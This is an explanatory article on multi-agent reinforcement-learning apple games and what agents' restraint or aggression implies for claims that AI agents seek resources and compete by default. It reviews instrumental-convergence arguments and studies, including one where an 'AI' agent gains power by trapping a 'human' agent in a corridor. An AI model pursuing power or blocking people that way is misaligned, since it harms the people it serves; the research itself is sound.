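# Restraint and sharing among reinforcement-learning agents as evidence against default competitive drives

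## The games in which agents can share, attack or hold back

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared world. Since 2017, researchers have used it to study conflict and cooperation, mostly in small grid games about collecting apples. Some agents trained together in these games fight over the apples, while others, under similar rules, share them, take turns or leave some to regrow.

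How agents behave in these games bears on the claim that capable AI agents have a default competitive drive, a tendency to take resources from others or block their access that would arise for most goals and most ways of training. Peaceful behavior counts against this claim only if the agents could have acted otherwise. Restraint therefore means not attacking or over-harvesting when the agent is able to. The rules of each game determine whether agents can do these things and how much reward they get for doing them.

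### How the agents learn

A reinforcement-learning agent repeats the same loop many millions of times. It observes its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and observes how its surroundings have changed. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions based on what it observes. The agent is not told that apples are good or what a weapon is for. Its policy is close to random early in training, and training shifts it towards actions that led to more reward.

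In the first of these experiments, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) gave each agent a neural network that estimated the long-run reward from each available action. The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes took a random one so that it kept trying alternatives. After each step, training moved the estimate for the chosen action towards the reward received plus the highest estimate for any action in the next situation.

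The discount factor, written γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much an agent values later reward. An apple t steps away is worth γ^t apples now. With γ = 0.99, the usual setting in Leibo and colleagues' experiments, an apple 25 steps away is worth 0.78 apples now, compared with 0.07 when γ = 0.9. A higher discount factor makes an agent more patient, which can favor aggression as well as restraint, because either may bring reward only later.

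With several agents in one world, the standard mathematical description is a Markov game. It consists of:

- a set of states (where every agent and apple is at a given moment);
- a set of actions for each player;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and everybody's actions together;
- a reward for each player.

In the apple games, each agent sees only the part of the grid around it. The reward rule determines how much the agents' interests conflict. If their rewards always sum to zero, one agent's gain is another's loss, and if all agents receive the same reward, they have no reason to compete. The apple games fall between these extremes because each agent has its own score, but all the scores can rise or fall together.

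Most of the experiments use independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment. The actions of a co-player (another agent in the same game) affect the agent, and these effects change as the co-player learns, but the agent does not reason about why. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls such an agent a naive learner, because it does not take into account that a change in its own policy may lead another agent to change its policy. These agents cannot agree to cooperate, so any restraint they show is learned from their own rewards.

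### Greed and fear

The conflict of interest in the apple games descends from a much older and simpler model, in which two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting. Four payoffs describe it:

- R, the reward each gets when both cooperate;
- P, the punishment each gets when both defect;
- S, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector;
- T, the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator.

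Leibo and colleagues count the game as a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and when at least one of two further inequalities, called greed and fear, holds. Greed is T > R, meaning a player does better by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating too. Fear is P > S, meaning a player facing a defector does better by defecting than by cooperating. Both terms refer only to payoffs and don't imply that an agent feels anything.

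In the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, every condition for a social dilemma holds. Mutual cooperation pays each player 3, which is more than mutual defection (1) or being exploited (0). Two cooperators also earn more together each round than two players who take turns exploiting each other (6 against 4). Whatever the other player does, defecting pays one point more than cooperating, with 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator (greed) and 1 instead of 0 against a defector (fear). Two players who each reason correctly therefore end up with 1 apiece when they could have had 3.

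Two other classic games keep only one of the motives.

| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | no | yes |

In the Stag Hunt, a player who trusts the other to cooperate has no reason to defect. Defection there comes from distrust rather than from a drive to take what others have.

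A single choice between cooperating and defecting leaves out most of what happens in an apple game. An agent there acts over hundreds of steps and has to learn how to attack, or how to harvest without waste, before it can be said to choose either. Leibo and colleagues therefore applied the labels "cooperative" and "defecting" to policies rather than actions. A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game in which all agents do better if all cooperate, but greed or fear gives each a reason to defect. R, P, S and T become the long-run returns of whole policies. Researchers estimate these returns in simulation by playing policies labelled cooperative and policies labelled defecting against each other in every combination and averaging the scores.

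For a game with a weapon, Leibo and colleagues suggest that researchers label policies by measuring how aggressive each one is and setting two cut-offs. Policies below the lower cut-off count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between get no label. Whether a game is a dilemma therefore depends partly on its rules and partly on which policies the researchers compared.

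### More than two players

With five players, a table of every combination becomes unwieldy. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, replaces it with two curves. The horizontal axis shows k, the number of other players who cooperate. The curve C(k) gives the payoff to a player who cooperates with them, and D(k) gives the payoff to a player who defects. For two players, the diagram contains the same four payoffs as the table: C(0) is S, D(0) is P, C(1) is R and D(1) is T.

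Suppose five players can each give up 1 point to produce a benefit of 3 points, which all five share equally. Each player, including the contributor, then receives 0.6 points from every contribution.

| Other players who cooperate (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for cooperating, C(k) | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Payoff for defecting, D(k) | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

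The defecting curve is 0.4 above the cooperating curve everywhere, so selfish players who choose well all defect and get nothing, though each would have got 2 if all had cooperated. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the conditions for a social dilemma with many players. Each player must get more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects (here 2 against 0), and more than a lone cooperator would get (2 against −0.4). D(k) must also exceed C(k) either when few others cooperate, which the paper calls fear, or when many do, which it calls greed. The example has both. The list has no counterpart to the two-player condition 2R > T + S.

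Du and colleagues also use the minimum viable coalition, which is the smallest number of cooperators who each do better than they would if everybody defected. In the example it is two, since two contributors get 0.2 each. Each would still gain by defecting on the other, so a viable coalition need not be stable.

### Gathering, Harvest and Cleanup

All three games take place on a grid. In their original versions, an agent gets a reward of 1 for stepping on an apple, and an episode of Gathering or Harvest lasts 1,000 steps. The games differ in what makes apples reappear.

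**Gathering** has two players, and its apples return after a fixed number of steps whatever the players do, so nobody can ruin the supply. Each agent can also fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a set time. Firing earns no reward, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself for a while, and the only form of restraint is not firing. Leibo and colleagues varied both the wait for a new apple and the length of the removal, which changes how scarce apples are and how much a successful attack is worth. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) still uses the game, with both times set at 25 steps and a larger map that has about 120 places for apples.

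**Harvest** adds a second way to do harm, which is to eat every apple in a patch. An eaten apple grows back only if other apples are nearby, and it grows back faster the more there are. A bare patch therefore stays bare until the episode ends. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game, and later versions changed the regrowth rates. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster reimplementation of many such games, has the slowest regrowth of the three versions below. The table gives the chance, at each step, that an apple regrows in an empty spot.

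| Apples within two squares | Perolat and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

With one neighbouring apple left, a new apple takes an average of 100 steps to appear in the first version, 200 in the second and 1,000 in the third. This difference alone makes it impossible to compare scores from different papers on "Harvest".

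In a block of four apples under Hughes and colleagues' rule, an agent that eats one leaves three standing, and the missing apple grows back after 20 steps on average. If the agent eats only the fourth apple each time it regrows, it collects roughly 50 over a full episode. If it eats all four at once, none grow back. For an agent alone with the patch, the better choice depends on how much it values future reward. The future crop from three standing apples is worth about 5 to an agent with γ = 0.99, which is more than the three apples are worth now, but only about 0.5 to an agent with γ = 0.9, which should strip the patch.

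Adding a second agent changes the incentives even for a patient one. The second agent can take any apple the first leaves, gaining the whole apple while bearing only part of the resulting loss. Perolat and colleagues describe this as a trap that an agent cannot escape through its own restraint alone, even if it sees the trap coming.

**Cleanup** separates the apples from the thing that keeps them growing. The apples are in a field, and a river some distance away fills with waste. In Hughes and colleagues' version, which has five players, a new piece of waste appears with probability 0.5 at each step until waste covers 40% of the river. Apple growth falls in a straight line as waste rises and stops at that point. Guo and colleagues write the chance of regrowth as

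$$P = \alpha \cdot \min\left(\max\left(\frac{d-\theta_d}{\theta_r-\theta_d},\,0\right),\,1\right)$$

where d is the polluted share of the river, α is the fastest growth rate, θ_d is the share at which growth stops and θ_r the lower share at which growth runs at full speed. With θ_d at 0.4 and θ_r at 0, a river one-tenth polluted gives three-quarters of full growth, and a river one-fifth polluted gives half.

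Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent cannot pick apples while it cleans, which *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) treats as central to the dilemma. A selfish agent does best in the field while others clean the river, but if every agent stays in the field, none of them gets any apples. Hughes and colleagues start each episode with the river already saturated, so no apples grow until an agent cleans. Guo and colleagues start with 50 clean steps.

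Economists would call Harvest a commons dilemma and Cleanup a public goods dilemma. An agent cooperates in Harvest by holding back, whereas in Cleanup it has to do unrewarded work. A group that fails at Cleanup may contain only idle agents, not aggressive ones, so its failure would be little evidence of a drive to take from others.

These games are old by the standards of the field, but researchers still use them. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Harvest and Cleanup with hidden rules for agents that run on large language models, and kept the same definition of a sequential social dilemma.

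### Two kinds of beam

"Zapping" means different things in different papers. One form, the time-out beam, temporarily removes a player from the game and gives the shooter no reward. In Perolat and colleagues' Harvest, a single hit removes a player for 25 steps. The agent that fires loses only the time it spends chasing and aiming, and it may gain the apples its absent rival would have eaten. *Gossip Agents* (2026) uses a version of Harvest with this kind of beam.

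Hughes and colleagues put a fining beam in both Harvest and Cleanup. A hit takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target, and the shooter loses nothing if it misses. The target stays on the map and can keep eating, so after a hit the shooter has one point less and just as many rivals. It can recover the point only if the target later behaves differently, for example by keeping away from a patch with few apples left. People who study human cooperation would call this costly punishment.

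The time-out beam is therefore the better test of restraint, because an agent that could remove a rival without penalty, and does not, has passed up a possible gain. A selfish agent gives up very little by never firing the fining beam, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence. Some versions combine the two effects. The Cleanup in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* has a single beam that deducts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, and also removes the target for 25 steps.

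### Measuring what a group does

One agent's score is a poor guide to how well a group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures. In an episode with N agents and T steps, Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i. Researchers average each measure over many episodes.

Collective return, which Perolat and colleagues also call efficiency, is the reward of the whole group per step:

$$U = \frac{\sum_i R_i}{T}$$

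The players' total reward has limits as a measure of performance. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) point out in *Melting Pot 2.0*, a large collection of multi-agent games, that this total is always zero in a zero-sum game, however well or badly anyone plays.

Equality compares every agent's total with every other's:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}$$

Suppose two agents collect 30 and 10 apples. The double sum counts the gap of 20 twice, which makes 40. The denominator is 2 × 2 × 40 = 160, so equality is 1 − 40/160 = 0.75. If one agent takes all 40 apples, equality is 0.5, the lowest possible value for two agents without fines, although it may look moderately fair. This minimum is 1/N for N agents, so it drops to 0.2 for five. Fines can push equality below the minimum by making an agent's total negative. For example, two agents with totals of 10 and −5 have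 an equality of −0.5.

Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i$$

Here tᵢ is the average step at which agent i received a positive reward. A group that eats steadily through 1,000 steps has a value near 500, while one that eats everything on the map at a constant rate in the first 100 steps has a value near 50.

Peace is the average number of agents in play, that is, not serving a time-out:

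$$P = \frac{NT - (\text{total steps spent in time-out})}{T}$$

If twelve agents each spend 100 of 1,000 steps in time-out, peace is (12,000 − 1,200)/1,000 = 10.8 out of a possible 12. The measure counts only hits, so a group that fires often but misses can score as peaceful. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues measured how often agents fire relative to the time both are in play, which is closer to measuring intent. Peace is also not useful in a game with only a fining beam, because fined agents stay in play. For Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues count the waste that agents clear.

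None of these numbers measures restraint by itself. Sustainability can be high because every agent holds back and the patch of apples lasts, or because half of the agents are in time-out at any moment. Distinguishing the two cases also requires looking at peace or the firing rate.

### Who supplies the reward

How strongly an instance of restraint counts as evidence depends on whether the agent was trained on extrinsic reward alone or also on intrinsic reward. Extrinsic reward comes from the game, such as 1 for collecting an apple, −1 for hitting another agent with a fining beam and −50 for being hit. Intrinsic reward is a term the designers add, such as a penalty for unequal outcomes, and the agent trains on the sum of the two. If the designers deducted half a point for every apple by which an agent leads its neighbour, an agent with ten apples beside a neighbour with four would have a total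 of 7, and each further apple would add half a point instead of 1.

A selfish agent trains only on its own extrinsic reward. Guo and colleagues' *SocialJax* also includes a common reward, in which every agent receives the group's total and no conflict of interest remains. When a selfish agent has a time-out beam but leaves its rivals alone, the reason must be the game or what the agent managed to learn. An agent trained with an added penalty may hold back only because of that penalty.

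## What the claim of competition by default says

The argument for default competition is older than the apple games. It starts from the observation that some resources, such as money, energy and computing power, are useful for almost any goal. Agents with very different final goals may therefore all want these resources, an idea called instrumental convergence, and may come into conflict over them.

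### From useful resources to competition

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain drives, meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk about the paper, applies the argument to any sufficiently powerful system, including neural networks.

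*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the standard example, a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, and nothing in its goal discourages stealing either. Acting early also lets a system keep others from using a resource. If others already hold the resource, the system has a motive to get it by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Trade is not competition in the sense that matters here, because the other side agrees to it. An agent can want more resources without having any tendency to seize them. As a remedy, Omohundro proposed giving such systems goals that include the good of others, backed by laws and enforcement.

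The best-known version of the thesis comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would raise their chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. A default competitive drive is likewise a tendency in agents' behavior, whatever produces it.

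Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition is strongest for an agent with no serious rivals. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips could go on using spare resources to check that it had really made 32. Bostrom was much less sure about agents competing with others of similar power. Such an agent may find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort, or that rivals have already taken everything within reach. He wrote that the strategic considerations were not yet well understood. The agents in the apple games have similar power, so the games are the kind of case where his argument is least definite.

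Useful resources lead to competition only if several more conditions hold. The resource has to be scarce enough that one agent's use leaves less for another. Taking it, or blocking access to it, has to be easier than trading, waiting or finding more. The agent's goal has to give little or no weight to the harm this does to others, and the agent has to discover all this by reasoning or trial and error. In Gathering, an agent with more apples around it than it can eat gains nothing by firing at its rival, however useful apples are.

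### Three versions of the claim

"Agents compete by default" can mean at least three different things:

- the possibility claim: competing pays in some environments;
- the incentive claim: competing pays for most goals in most shared environments;
- the training claim: ordinary training produces agents that compete.

Hardly anyone disputes the possibility claim, which is that attacking or obstructing others can benefit an agent in some environments. Chess is enough to establish it, since one player can win only if the other loses. An experiment in which agents learn to fight over apples in a single game with one set of rules supports only this claim, so it adds little to the case for default competition.

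The incentive claim is about payoffs. Evidence against it would be a broad sample of goals and shared environments in which the best available policy usually neither takes from others nor blocks them. One peaceful game would not be enough. The apple games are a limited test because every agent in them has the same goal, eating apples. However much researchers vary the rules, they learn nothing about agents that have other goals.

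If agents could easily attack and gain from it but learned not to, that would be evidence against the training claim, especially if it happened in many games. Selfish agents do sometimes hold back. But not every peaceful agent counts as evidence. If the designers added a penalty for unequal outcomes, they counteracted the drive, which Omohundro's definition allows for, so he too would have expected a peaceful result.

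For a competitive drive to be the default, meaning that it tends to arise for most goals and most ways of training, the training claim must be true. People who believe the training claim usually do so because of the incentive claim.

### A direct test in a small grid

Testing the incentive claim means varying the agents' goals. Harris and Simon Suo did this in 2022, in a three-part study of how two agents with many possible goals value the same positions on a grid. They built on a measure called POWER, which Alexander Turner and colleagues had proposed the year before for a single agent. An agent has high POWER in a given state if it could do well from there under many different reward functions:

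$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here R is a reward function drawn at random, and V*_R(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from state s under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent gets whatever it does next. 𝔼 is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front turns the total into something like a reward per step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

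Suppose the reward in each state is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one place forever gets that place's reward at every step, so its POWER is the average reward, 0.5. An agent that can enter either of two rooms, but can never leave the one it enters, will choose the room with the higher reward. The higher of two such rewards averages 2/3, so this agent's POWER is 2/3. With three rooms it is 3/4. More options mean more POWER, and this follows almost directly from the definition.

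The two-agent version has a "human" agent and an "AI" agent, both of them simple programs. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw a pair of reward functions, one for each agent.
2. Find the human agent's best policy while the AI agent moves at random, as if it were part of nature.
3. Freeze the human agent's policy and find the AI agent's best policy against it.
4. Put the two policies together and calculate how much reward each agent can expect from every state.

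Averaging over many pairs gives each agent's POWER in each state. The order of the steps reflects the assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that, by comparison, people would seem to stand still. The human agent's policy is the best one before the AI agent optimizes, but usually isn't afterwards.

The first grid is three by three. Each agent can be in any cell, which makes 81 states, and the two can share a cell and pass through each other. An agent in the center has more moves than one in a corner. When both agents always have the same reward function, the human agent gains if the AI agent has more options. The human agent even does slightly better in a corner with the AI agent in the center (POWER of 0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because the AI agent is more competent and has the same reward function.

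When Harris and Suo drew the two reward functions independently, the human agent did worse the more options the AI agent had.

| | Identical goals | Independent goals |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the agents' rewards | 1 | 0 |
| Effect on the human agent's POWER when the AI agent has more options | rises | falls |
| Effect on the AI agent's POWER when the human agent has more options | rises | almost none |
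| Correlation between the agents' POWER | 1 | about −0.5 |

The negative correlation means that states good for one agent tend to be bad for the other, even though their goals are unrelated. Harris and Suo call this instrumental misalignment by default. They also mixed the two cases, giving the agents identical rewards some of the time and independent rewards the rest. The correlation in POWER stayed negative until the correlation between the rewards reached about 0.2, a figure that depends heavily on how they mixed the cases.

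This is the most direct formal support for the incentive claim, but it is weaker than it looks. The conflict comes from the reward functions, not from any resource on the grid. They assign a value to each pair of positions, so the AI agent changes the human agent's available rewards whenever it moves. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, neither could have affected the other, and with independent goals the correlation in POWER would have been zero. Almost all the harm also falls on the human agent. The AI agent exploits the human agent's frozen policy so well that the human agent's position hardly matters to it, so it has very little reason to confine the human agent.

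The third part of the study is closer to competition in the usual sense. Harris and Suo moved the agents to a maze with 31 cells and, in some runs, barred them from occupying the same cell. This rule reduced conflict between short-sighted agents, because both now did better by keeping apart, but it increased conflict between far-sighted agents. The AI agent had its highest POWER in the states where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. The researchers were surprised that blocking became valuable quite suddenly as they raised the discount factor.

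So blocking another agent can be useful even when the two have unrelated goals. It is harder to tell from these results whether blocking is useful for most goals, because POWER is an average over goals, and a position can have high POWER because a minority of them benefit from it a great deal. To find out, one would have to count the sampled reward functions for which the best policy closes off the corridor.

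Harris and Suo acknowledged other limits. They ran hundreds of experiments and described a handful, which they presented as proof that such effects can exist, not as a systematic survey. One agent dominates the other by design, and they said their measure is of little use for two roughly equal opponents, such as chess players. The AI agent has all the information it needs about the human agent's policy, and both policies are calculated optima, without the errors of trial-and-error learning. The human agent also can't respond. In the apple games, an agent that is attacked can learn to avoid the attacker or fire back, which may make attacking less worthwhile.

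### What "most goals" means

Harris and Suo chose to draw random goals with every reward between 0 and 1 equally likely. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) examined how much can follow without a choice of this kind. His agents choose whatever has the best expected outcome according to their own values. He assumes almost nothing about those values, except that every outcome is equally likely to be an agent's favorite. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

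Tarsney proved that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose an option that offers everything another does and more, and almost certain to choose it if it extends the range in every direction. An all-purpose resource such as money comes close to extending the range this way, which is why he finds a "grain of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals.

However, the ranking fails when a choice involves giving something up, as real choices usually do. With four possible outcomes, one option might let the agent rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. Another might let it name a favorite, which then has a probability of 1/2, while the others have 1/6 each. An agent that is content with every outcome except one should rule that one out, since this makes a good result certain instead of 5/6 likely. An agent that cares about only one outcome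 should name it, for a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither option gives more power in general. Which one most agents choose depends on how many are easy to please and how many are hard, and Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of options by power can avoid this problem.

Harris and Suo's figure of −0.5 therefore applies to one way of drawing goals, and another way could give a different figure. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict behavior better for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything serves almost every goal. He expects it to predict much less in a world of many agents where none has a real chance of that much control. Harris and Suo's AI agent, which knows its opponent's policy and optimizes against it, is much closer to absolute power than any one of the five players in Cleanup.

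Tarsney also left open whether one agent's power comes at another's expense, which is the question that matters most for competition. His example is a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking it from the others. Once people want different toppings and won't defer, one person can be sure of getting their way only if the others can't stop them. He thinks power must then come at least partly at others' expense, but he did not work out when, or how strongly.

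### From useful to pursued

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to a different step. Bostrom's thesis moves from the claim that certain things would help agents achieve their goals to the claim that agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may not pursue something just because it would help with one of them.

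The argument that AI could destroy humanity's future requires an even stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad argues that the leading defenses of instrumental convergence don't establish this. Someone could accept his conclusion and still believe in a default competitive drive, since agents that rob each other of apples wouldn't establish the stronger claim either. Thorstad also doesn't claim that capable agents will be harmless.

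His criticism of the mathematics applies more directly. Turner and colleagues proved that, for most reward functions, states with more options have at least as much POWER. They conjectured that far-sighted agents would therefore tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad replies that the number of options depends on how the modeler describes the world. In Turner and colleagues' model, most goals favor avoiding shutdown because shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. If the modeler replaces that state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep, the same reasoning implies that most agents would choose to enter the network. The two-room example has the same weakness. If the modeler splits one room into two and draws a separate reward for each half, POWER rises from 2/3 to 3/4 although the building is unchanged.

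Thorstad also doubts that counting possible goals reveals much about a particular agent. The theorem works by swapping the rewards of different states and counting how many of the resulting reward functions favor keeping options open. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two values were swapped. That doesn't mean the person came close to being one, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random. Training doesn't assign values at random either, and Turner and colleagues' model doesn't include training.

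His evidence that training will produce decent goals is weaker. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. An answer to a hypothetical question shows that a model can describe good conduct, but it may act differently when it has a task to finish.

### How incentives and training come apart

Training could produce peaceful agents even if competition were useful for most goals. The simplest reason is that designers choose the rewards. A reward function chosen for a particular purpose may belong to the minority for which competition isn't useful, and Tarsney grants that real AI systems may predictably have values that make them uninterested in power.

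An agent can also look peaceful because it has failed to learn that attacking would help it. In Gathering, an agent benefits from removing its rival only if it then collects more apples than it would have otherwise, and its training has to link those later apples to the earlier shots. A better learner might attack in the same game. Omohundro made his claim about powerful systems, so a defender can fairly set aside agents that are peaceful only because they are unskilled.

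Ordinary training could also produce competitive agents even if competing helped with only a few goals, because researchers often train agents in games where winning means beating someone. Agents can also learn to defect when they would all do better by cooperating. With the Stag Hunt payoffs given earlier, cooperating is the better choice only if the other player cooperates more than half the time. Against a player who cooperates 40% of the time, cooperating yields an average of 1.6 and defecting yields 1.8. Two agents that both start out cooperating less than half the time can therefore learn to defect and get 1 each instead of 4.

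Habits can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Thorstad cites an experiment by Shah and colleagues (2022) in which an agent learned to harvest trees as fast as it could in places where they were plentiful. When the researchers moved it to new surroundings, it cut down the forest it depended on.

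## When selfish agents learn not to attack

Selfish agents with a time-out beam give the training claim its most direct test, and some of them rarely fire. An agent might hold its fire for four reasons:

- no gain: it would collect no more apples with its rival out of the way;
- lack of skill: attacking would pay, but the agent has not learned to aim, or to connect its shots with the apples that follow;
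- cost: attacking uses up more time or points than it brings in;
- retaliation: the target or another agent would hit back and leave the attacker worse off.

Greater capability affects each of these differently, so it matters which one kept a particular group of agents peaceful.

### Scarce apples and long time-outs

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of selfish agents in Gathering for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes. They repeated the training while varying how long a new apple took to appear and how long a time-out lasted.

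Agents became highly aggressive where apples were slow to return or time-outs were long. They fired less where apples were plentiful or time-outs were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed the firing rate, the rate almost always rose.

Late in training, agents still chose one action in ten at random from a list of eight, one of which was firing. Even an agent that had learned never to fire would therefore have fired about 12 times in a 1,000-step episode.

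A simplified example shows why the apple supply and the length of the time-out both matter. Suppose an agent can collect at most one apple every 5 steps. If the map produces an apple every 2 steps, two agents can both collect at full speed, and removing one does not help the other. If the map produces an apple only every 10 steps, each agent gets 0.05 apples per step when they share and 0.1 when alone. Removing the rival for 25 steps then gains the attacker 1.25 apples. If chasing and aiming take 10 steps, during which the attacker collects nothing, it gives up 0.5 apples, so the attack is worth making. With a time-out of 5 steps, the gain is only 0.25 apples, so the attacker would do better to keep collecting.

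The agents fired more when time-outs were longer, even though longer time-outs also made it worse to be hit. If the prospect of retaliation had been restraining them, longer time-outs might have made them more cautious.

Leibo and colleagues then played aggressive policies against peaceful ones to estimate the payoffs of each. In most of the settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma, the payoffs were those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. An attacker facing a peaceful rival gets the apples to itself for long stretches. Two attackers take turns knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an attacker never gets. In these settings, attacking was the better policy whatever the rival did, and the agents trained there learned to attack.

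### Patience, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents while keeping the games the same, both in Gathering and in a second game, Wolfpack. In Wolfpack, two agents called wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Defecting means hunting alone.

| Change to the agents | Firing in Gathering | Hunting alone in Wolfpack |
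|---|---|---|
| More patient (higher discount factor) | more | more |
| Larger store of past experience | less | less |
| Larger neural network | more | less |

Patience encourages attacks in Gathering because the attacker gives up apples now to get more later. In the example with a 25-step time-out, an agent with γ = 0.99 values the extra apples at 1.00 and the ones it misses while aiming at 0.48. An agent with γ = 0.9 values them at 0.16 and 0.33, so it should leave its rival alone. When apples were very abundant, even the patient agents did not learn to attack, because apples came back faster than one agent could pick them up and removing a rival gained it nothing.

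Leibo and colleagues compared agents that learned from stores of 100,000 and 1 million past steps, or 100 and 1,000 episodes. A larger store gives an agent more examples of how its rival behaves, which should help it both to aim and to dodge. The researchers explain the drop in firing by proposing that dodging benefits more. If so, the agents with more experience were no less able to attack, but their targets had become harder to hit, which made attacking less worthwhile.

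The effect of network size matters most for the argument about capable agents. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to hit the rival it has to track a moving target and line up a shot. Leibo and colleagues concluded that attacking needs a larger network than collecting peacefully. Some of the agents with smaller networks were therefore peaceful because they lacked the skill to attack, and they would be poor evidence against a default competitive drive.

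In Wolfpack, cooperating is harder than hunting alone because it requires coordination, while a lone hunter can ignore its partner. Some pairs learned to meet first and then chase the prey, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited nearby for its partner. Larger networks made both kinds of coordination easier to learn. The wolves also hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when a partner could share in it from further away.

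Leibo and colleagues suggested that the "default" policy, meaning the one that is easier to learn, is cooperation in situations like Gathering and defection in situations like Wolfpack. A default competitive drive would also have to appear in agents with ability to spare, but extra network capacity produced more attacks in Gathering and more teamwork in Wolfpack. The games also differ in what defection does to the other player. A wolf that hunts alone gives up a bonus but does not remove its partner from the game, as an attack in Gathering can.

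### Twelve agents on a commons

Agents in Harvest, unlike those in Gathering, can make apples scarce by eating patches bare. In experiments by Perolat and colleagues, an agent training alone on a small map learned to avoid this and came close to the best possible harvesting route. The researchers then put twelve selfish agents with time-out beams on a larger map and followed them through thousands of episodes. The group went through three phases.

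For about the first 900 episodes, apples were plentiful. The agents moved at random at first, and found enough apples to bring the group's total close to the highest it would ever reach. They also learned to stop tagging each other, because tagging brought them no detectable benefit. One likely reason is that an agent that removed one of its eleven rivals had to share the extra apples with the other ten, whereas in Gathering an agent that removes its only rival gets them all.

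From about episode 900, the agents were so good at finding and eating apples that patches had no time to recover. At the worst point, the map was bare about halfway through each episode. All the agents were worse off than when they had moved at random, and together they collected less than half as many apples.

Recovery began at about episode 1,500 with an increase in fighting. When only a few apples were left, an agent could tag a rival that was about to take one and eat the apple itself. The agents learned to do this first when apples were extremely scarce, and then when they were more and more abundant. The total harvest rose as attacks increased, until it slightly exceeded its original level and apples lasted for the whole episode.

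Attacks helped because a tagged agent spends 25 steps out of the game and eats nothing. To keep three of the twelve agents out at any moment, the group would need 0.12 hits per step, or 120 in an episode of 1,000 steps, which is ten per agent. The nine agents still in play could then eat freely with less risk of stripping the patches.

Perolat and colleagues checked this by running the experiment without the beam. Without it, the agents could not fight, and they often ran out of apples before the episode ended. Their final sustainability score was considerably lower than the fighting group's. Much of what the fighting group had learned was to keep some of its members from harvesting at all.

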